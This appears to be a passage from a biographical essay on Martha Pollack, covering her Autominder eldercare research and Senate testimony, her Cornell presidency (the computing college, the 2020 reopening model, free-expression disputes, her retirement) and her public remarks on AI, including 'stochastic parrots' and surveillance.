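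Pollack told the senators that technology was "not a panacea" and should never replace human care. But she expected it to help people live at home for longer, which most of them wanted, and to save public money. In her written statement, she noted that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, paid nearly 60% of the country's $132 billion annual nursing-home bill. She called this a "win-win" that could potentially save enormous amounts, though nobody had yet shown that Autominder kept anyone out of a nursing home.

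Pollack asked for a stable source of research money rather than a particular sum. The National Science Foundation paid for science and engineering but not clinical trials, and the National Institutes of Health had traditionally not paid for computer science. Projects like hers did not fit either agency's funding, so she proposed a joint programme. When the chairman, Larry Craig, asked the witnesses how they would spend half a billion dollars, Joseph Coughlin of MIT's AgeLab, who had earlier suggested tax credits for families and companies, wanted to create a market. Pollack thought incentives for companies were fine for short-term products, but she said most companies did not look far enough ahead to do the harder research. Autominder supports her view, since its main gaps were in sensing and inference.

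She would have set aside part of the money for experts to develop privacy policies. Many of the older adults her team had talked to were willing to give up some privacy if it helped them stay at home. But she worried about abuse once the technology became widespread, and said that encryption could solve only part of the problem. (She discussed surveillance again in public remarks in 2025.) Another witness, Stephen McConnell of the Alzheimer's Association, said that in the later stages of the disease, a relative or other surrogate would probably have to consent on the user's behalf.

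Pollack also rejected the "myth" that older people are afraid of technology. When Pearl's battery died during a field test at a nursing home, she said, the residents who missed their turn were very disappointed. Their disappointment shows that they liked the robot, but it is little evidence that they would want its reminders every day. She was more cautious about a robotic walker she demonstrated, which guides disoriented people with an arrow on a screen. Craig asked how someone who had forgotten the way would remember how to use it. She replied that field tests were only beginning, that pictures could replace the words, and that the walker would not be feasible for people whose dementia was past a certain point.

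Her 2005 survey did include one encouraging result with real users, from COACH, a Canadian system for people with much more severe impairment. COACH watches a person washing her hands and gives a spoken prompt when she misses a step. In a test with ten people who had moderate to severe dementia, it increased the number of steps they completed without a caregiver's help by 25%. But handwashing is a short, fixed sequence in front of a camera, which is much easier for a program to follow than someone's whole day.

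### Two decades later

Pollack told The Pennsylvania Gazette that Autominder could be on the market within a decade. The field has moved more slowly. In *Development of the DREAM System* (2021), Boot, Charness and colleagues were still setting out to establish proof of concept for an adaptive aid to help older adults remember what they intend to do.

People with memory loss still need reminders. In *Cognitive Reablement Using Digital Voice Assistants for People Living With Dementia* (2026), a person with dementia values reminders because a day without medication could lead to a seizure. A health professional in the same study says community nurses can't visit more than twice a day, although some patients need medicine three or four times.

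*Home-Based Digital Healthcare Interventions for Dementia* (2026) reviews 14 randomised trials of digital help for people with dementia and the relatives who care for them, covering much more than reminders. In the trials that measured use, adherence was between 65% and 85%. Dropout ranged from 8% to 25%, most commonly because caregivers were short of time or had trouble with the technology. Autominder might have had the same problem, since it needed a caregiver to enter the daily plan. These figures suggest that Pollack was right about people's willingness to use such technology and about the need to make it very easy to use. They do not show whether the idea behind Autominder was correct, that a well-timed reminder helps more than an alarm clock.

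## The Cornell presidency and her public views on AI

Cornell's trustees elected Pollack the university's 14th president in November 2016, after the unexpected death of her predecessor, Elizabeth Garrett. She took office on 17 April 2017. She had stopped doing research by then, but one of the larger changes of her presidency was in her own field.

### A college of computing

Since 1999 Cornell had had a Faculty of Computing and Information Science, with its own dean and professors but no students. Undergraduates who studied computing belonged to other colleges, such as engineering or arts and sciences. In December 2020 Ann S. Bowers, a Cornell graduate who had run Intel's personnel department in the 1970s, gave more than $100 million, and Cornell turned the faculty into a college named after her. Pollack recalls in *A Transformational Gift* that she met Bowers during her first year as president,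 on a trip to California to see Cornell's Silicon Valley community.

The gift completed a reorganisation that others had begun two decades earlier. Enrolments in computing had already grown about sixfold in a decade, and by 2022 about three quarters of Cornell's undergraduates were taking at least one of the college's courses. Undergraduates still enter Cornell through one of the other colleges, so the change probably did more for computing's budget and standing than for its students' daily lives.

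### Reopening the campus in 2020

On 30 June 2020, months before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, Pollack announced that Cornell would bring students back to its main campus in Ithaca, New York, while many universities were planning to teach online. She argued that reopening would be better for public health as well as for education. She based the health argument on a Cornell research team's calculation that two to ten times more people could catch the virus if teaching went online (Associated Press, 2020).

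The explanation was where students would live. Only 46% of undergraduates lived on campus, according to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Administration Defends Reopening Plan Even as Peers Do Otherwise* (2020). Many of the others had already signed leases, and many students said in a survey that they would return to Ithaca even if classes were online. Cornell could require tests of students who attended in person, but it would have much less power over students who only lived nearby. In *Why Cornell Will Reopen in the Fall* (2020), Pollack and her provost, Michael Kotlikoff, argued that for some universities a return with comprehensive screening might be safer than closure. Pollack told CNBC that the study was about conditions in Ithaca and did "not necessarily apply elsewhere".

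*Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* (Frazier, Cashore and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulation, which divided the population into groups, such as undergraduates in crowded housing, and tracked how many people in each were susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. On each simulated day some people caught the virus, and testing and contact tracing sent others into isolation or quarantine. The team compared a residential term, in which students had to take regular tests, with an online term, in which fewer students came back but those living off campus skipped more tests and were less careful about masks and distancing.

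Nobody knew the right numbers to put into the model. Starting from ten infected people, the tenth round of infections has about 62 cases if each case infects 1.2 others on average, but only three or four if each infects 0.9. Changing one uncertain number could shift the model's prediction by more than 500 infections, when the baseline was only about 250.

The team therefore looked for a decision that would hold up under many assumptions. They drew 200 sets of plausible values and simulated both kinds of term with each. The residential term had fewer infections in almost every case, and only slightly more in the exceptions. With most students taking two tests a week, it stayed below 1,000 infections under all but the most pessimistic assumptions. Cornell could also test more often or close the campus if cases rose. The team's June 2020 report was rougher, because they had no time to establish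 plausible ranges for three important numbers and used deliberately cautious values instead.

About 75% of students returned. Fewer than 250 people caught the virus in the autumn term, close to the model's middle scenario, although Frazier and colleagues call the match accidental. Students and employees had fewer than 1,044 infections over the whole academic year, fewer than at many similar universities that taught only online. The modellers had not foreseen that fraternity and sorority members and varsity athletes would spread the virus much more than other students. Cornell tested those groups more often in the spring.

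It is harder to know whether an online term would have been worse, because it never took place. Frazier and colleagues later fitted their model to the actual infections. They estimated that to match the residential result, more than 80% of the students who returned for an online term would have had to keep taking tests throughout it. That is a lot to expect when testing is voluntary, but the researchers were judging their own advice. The few other universities that tested as intensively also mostly controlled their outbreaks, which supports the testing more than the claim that an online term would have been worse. The decision still looks sound, and Pollack was right not to offer it as a rule for other universities.

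### Free expression

In her first State of the University address, in 2017, Pollack said that a university had a special responsibility to guarantee free expression, but that this did not protect harassment or serious threats, The Cornell Daily Sun reported. She added that institutions could set "reasonable, content-neutral limits" on when, where and how people speak. A noise limit, for example, is content-neutral if it applies to all speakers regardless of their message.

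On 23 March 2023 Cornell's Student Assembly voted unanimously for mandatory warnings about "traumatic" course material. A friend of the student who drafted the resolution had recently testified against a man she accused of sexually assaulting her. According to Middle Tennessee State University, the friend then had to read a novel with a graphic rape scene for a literature class, and it disturbed her deeply.

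Pollack rejected the resolution 11 days later. In Cornell University's *Mandating Content Warnings for Traumatic Content in the Classroom* (2023), she and Kotlikoff agreed that common courtesy might sometimes call for a warning, but they objected to making it compulsory. They argued that the resolution's list of topics was open-ended, so teachers could never be sure they had warned about everything, and that fear of censure would discourage them from letting a discussion go in unexpected directions. They also refused to let students skip such material without penalty, as the resolution proposed, because they considered learning to engage with difficult ideas a core part of a university education.

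The assembly's president, Valeria Valencia, answered that the resolution would not have infringed free speech and was meant to support students, according to Straight Arrow News' *Cornell rejects student proposal to add trigger warnings to syllabi*. Pollack's argument about teachers is stronger than her argument about students, which overstates what they had asked for, since anyone who opted out would have had to make up the missed work.

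Two weeks after the refusal, Pollack announced that freedom of expression would be Cornell's theme for the 2023–24 academic year, with speakers, exhibitions and training for faculty. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Year in Review With President Martha Pollack*, she said the university had been working on the theme for months but the dispute had sped up the announcement. She intended to defend both free speech and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, and she answered alumni who saw the programmes as a threat to free speech: "Let's not call attacks on DEI defenses of free speech."

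She returned to this in August 2023, seven weeks before Hamas attacked Israel, in a speech to new students that The Cornell Review's *The freedom to say anything and to question everything* quotes at length. She said the most complex challenges arise when two deeply held values are in tension, in this case free expression and being "a community of belonging".

### The Gaza war and her retirement

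In October 2023 a Cornell history professor said the Hamas attack had "exhilarated" him, and later apologised. The same month, a student threatened online to kill Jewish students and "shoot up" the kosher dining hall. He pleaded guilty the following April. Cornell cancelled classes for a day after the threats, and Pollack wrote, "We will not tolerate antisemitism at Cornell," according to JTA's *Cornell University president Martha Pollack says she will retire* (2024).

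Some critics thought she had done far too little. In January 2024 Jon Lindseth, a former trustee, called on her to resign, but the trustees stood by her. Lindseth contrasted her response to terrorism and antisemitism with her "swift and strong" reaction to the murder of George Floyd in 2020, and he blamed Cornell's DEI programmes for the difference. The comparison is a reasonable test of consistency, because a president who speaks out forcefully about one atrocity will face questions about the next. But even if her later statement was weaker, that does not show that DEI programmes were the cause.

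Other critics thought she was too hard on protesters. Over the winter break the administration had introduced an interim policy on protests without going through Cornell's faculty and student governance bodies. The Faculty Senate, the Student Assembly and the University Assembly all passed resolutions condemning this, according to The Cornell Review's *President Martha Pollack to Retire In June* (2024). In March there were 24 arrests at Day Hall, the main administration building, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. When pro-Palestinian students set up an encampment in April, Cornell did not send in the police, but it suspended six of them, citing "unreasonably loud chants and behaviour". Times Higher Education's *Cornell University president Martha Pollack to step down* (2024) notes that the protest was peaceful and away from classrooms.

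Pollack's principle from 2017 allows rules against noise and tents, as long as they apply to everyone. Critics complained that the rules were too harsh and had been adopted in the wrong way, which can be true even of neutral rules. The protesters eventually took the encampment down themselves. Pollack then wrote that it had clearly violated university policies, but thanked them for remaining peaceful. Fox News reported that her gratitude disgusted some Jewish students, parents and professors. Acknowledging that the protesters had been peaceful also made it harder to defend the suspensions as a matter of safety.

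By then she had announced, on 9 May 2024, that she would retire at the end of June. "This decision is mine and mine alone," she wrote in a statement quoted in WSKG's *Cornell University president announces retirement* (2024). According to longer extracts in Townhall, she had begun to consider retiring the previous autumn and had decided over the December break. She had been ready to act three times but had put it off because of events at Cornell or elsewhere. She did not want to delay again, because the university needed time for a smooth transition and she did not want to disrupt graduation. After five decades in research and academia, she wrote, "I'm ready for a new chapter in my life." She described the pandemic, the national debate about race and the war as enormous challenges, but did not give them as her reason for leaving.

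Many people suspected that Pollack had further reasons for resigning, since the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania had resigned under pressure months earlier. The Cornell Review saw her short notice as a sign of a serious rift within the administration or with the trustees. It gave no direct evidence of a rift, and the postponements she described would also explain the short notice. If her dates are right, she decided to resign before Lindseth's letter, though well after the conflict on campus had begun. Kotlikoff succeeded her as interim president.

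### Generative AI at Cornell

Cornell launched an initiative to promote AI research in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release made AI a problem for teachers who assigned essays. In her 2023 interview with The Cornell Daily Sun, Pollack left it to teachers to decide how students could use AI, as she did with content warnings. Some had already widened their definition of plagiarism to include AI-generated text. She said that whether students should let ChatGPT write a first draft depended on the purpose of the course. One course might teach students to build on such a draft, because they would have to do so at work, while another might teach the fundamentals. The drawback of leaving this to teachers is that students may have to follow different rules in different courses.

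She was more definite about admissions, for which she had set up a presidential task force in December 2022. She said AI would not make the decisions, but that Cornell was investigating how machine learning could complement the process. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a program that sorts or summarises applications can affect who gets a place even if a person makes every final decision.

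### The Dartmouth talk

Pollack gave her fullest known account of AI and universities at Dartmouth on 21 April 2025, in a conversation with Philip Hanlon, a former Dartmouth president whom she had succeeded as provost at Michigan. Dartmouth College's *AI and the Mission of Higher Education* (2025) is the page for the event's recording and has no transcript. The quotations come from an article in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth's *Former Cornell president Martha Pollack ’79 urges universities to embrace artificial intelligence* (2025), and may not be exact.

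She argued mainly that universities should embrace AI, partly to win back the public's trust. She wanted them to teach students about AI, use it in the classroom and use it to run more efficiently. She thought students should learn how to use AI well, "but also when not to use it". She said that changing how people teach was very hard but necessary, and gave examples of faculty who were already trying, such as law professors who were asking chatbots to simulate a jury's reactions.

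The advice about when not to use AI addresses a problem similar to one in her own research, though she is not reported to have made the connection. Autominder sometimes withheld a reminder to give the user a chance to remember unaided. Students who can get an essay on request also risk losing practice, and they usually have no program that withholds help for this reason.

Pollack also worried that universities might price themselves out of the market if an AI education cost 50 cents and a Dartmouth education cost $50. But she thought the relationship between students and professors would remain central, because people are social animals. These two points are hard to reconcile, since in 2023 she had attributed Cornell's high costs to the expense of excellent faculty, laboratories and libraries. If universities keep the professors, AI can save money mainly on administration, which will not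 close a hundredfold gap in price. Her experience at Michigan suggests that even administrative savings are hard to achieve, since the plan for shared staff set off a revolt over savings of about $5 million a year. Her better answer to cheap AI teaching is that students pay for the company of other people, which a chatbot cannot provide.

She ended by calling on faculty to lead the discussion of AI's ethical and cultural effects. She said it was "the moment for the humanities to shine", but that this would take rigorous thought and "not just critique".

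She made a similar case in her latest known remarks on AI, at a Michigan panel on 13 November 2025. According to the University of Michigan's *Time for Reinvention*, she read out a passage in which Socrates worries about what writing will do to memory and knowledge, and compared it to current fears about education. She said AI would "impact, but not obviate, the need for higher education". The comparison is reassuring because writing turned out well, but chatbots compete with teachers in a way that books never did. They can do students' writing, and they can answer questions, which Socrates complained that written texts cannot do.

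Pollack was on the board of IBM, which sells AI, when she urged universities to adopt AI. The announcement of the Michigan panel, the University of Michigan's *Innovation Insights* (2025), lists the board seat in her biography, but Dartmouth's page does not. An audience should know about the seat, though it is no reason to reject her arguments.

### "Stochastic parrots"

At Dartmouth, Pollack also said that the big change behind recent AI was scale, with far more computing power, storage and data, and the internet acting as "a massive sensor". She cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argues that methods which exploit computing power have repeatedly beaten attempts to build human knowledge into programs. According to the newspaper, she then said that researchers should give up looking for "simple ways to think about the contents of minds". Her wording is almost identical to a sentence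 in Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, so she was probably reading it out. Sutton's argument counts against much of the work she is known for, because SPIRIT needed explicit rules about beliefs and actions, and her group wrote Autominder's reminder rules by hand.

Her best-known remark about language models is the newspaper's next sentence: "These things are just stochastic parrots — and yet, they're astonishingly good at it." The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase in a 2021 paper. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argued that a language model strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together in its training text, without reference to what they mean, much as a parrot repeats words without understanding them.

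The description has considerable merit. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of a text and can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. People readily assume there is a mind behind fluent language, and the phrase is a warning against that assumption. Bender still holds this view. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025), a forum of 15 scholars, she argues against using chatbots for learning, while another contributor thinks academics underrate them.

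The main objection is that predicting text may involve understanding it. For example, being able to calculate helps a model predict the last line of a correct calculation. Developers also train current models further by rewarding correct answers, so the models no longer learn only by imitating text.

Events since the talk have strengthened this objection. In November 2026, 19 months later, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and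 Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude could not have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had published one, and an argument that merely sounded right would have failed the checks.

The proof does not settle whether Claude understands mathematics as a person does, or whether a model's words refer to anything in the world, which was Bender's original concern. But "just" now looks like the wrong word, and the second half of Pollack's remark, "astonishingly good", has held up better than "parrots".

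### Surveillance and other risks

When someone in the Dartmouth audience asked what concerned her most about AI, Pollack named surveillance by authoritarian governments. "AI brings the emperor closer," she said, adding that this kept her up at night. She seems to have been alluding to a Chinese saying, that heaven is high and the emperor is far away, which people use of places where the government has little control. Governments could already record their citizens' calls and movements, but they never had enough people to go through the recordings. Machine learning removes much of that limit. Pollack had already told the Senate in 2004 that she feared abuse of monitoring technology in the home.

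She also signed an open letter on managing progress in AI with 18 other past, present and future presidents of AAAI, including Barbara Grosz and Eric Horvitz. Its broader list of risks includes errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, help for "bad actors" and effects on jobs. The signatories wanted governments to "insightfully regulate applications", encourage good risk assessment and fund university research on large models. They asked companies to give academics access to their models and to share information about their safety work. They also urged AAAI to do more on safety and reliability, and to study AI's immediate and longer-term effects.

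The letter is a group statement, general enough for people with quite different views to sign. It does not mention loss of human control over AI, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Pollack's own views on these two subjects, and on how governments should regulate AI, are unknown, because no statement by her has been found.
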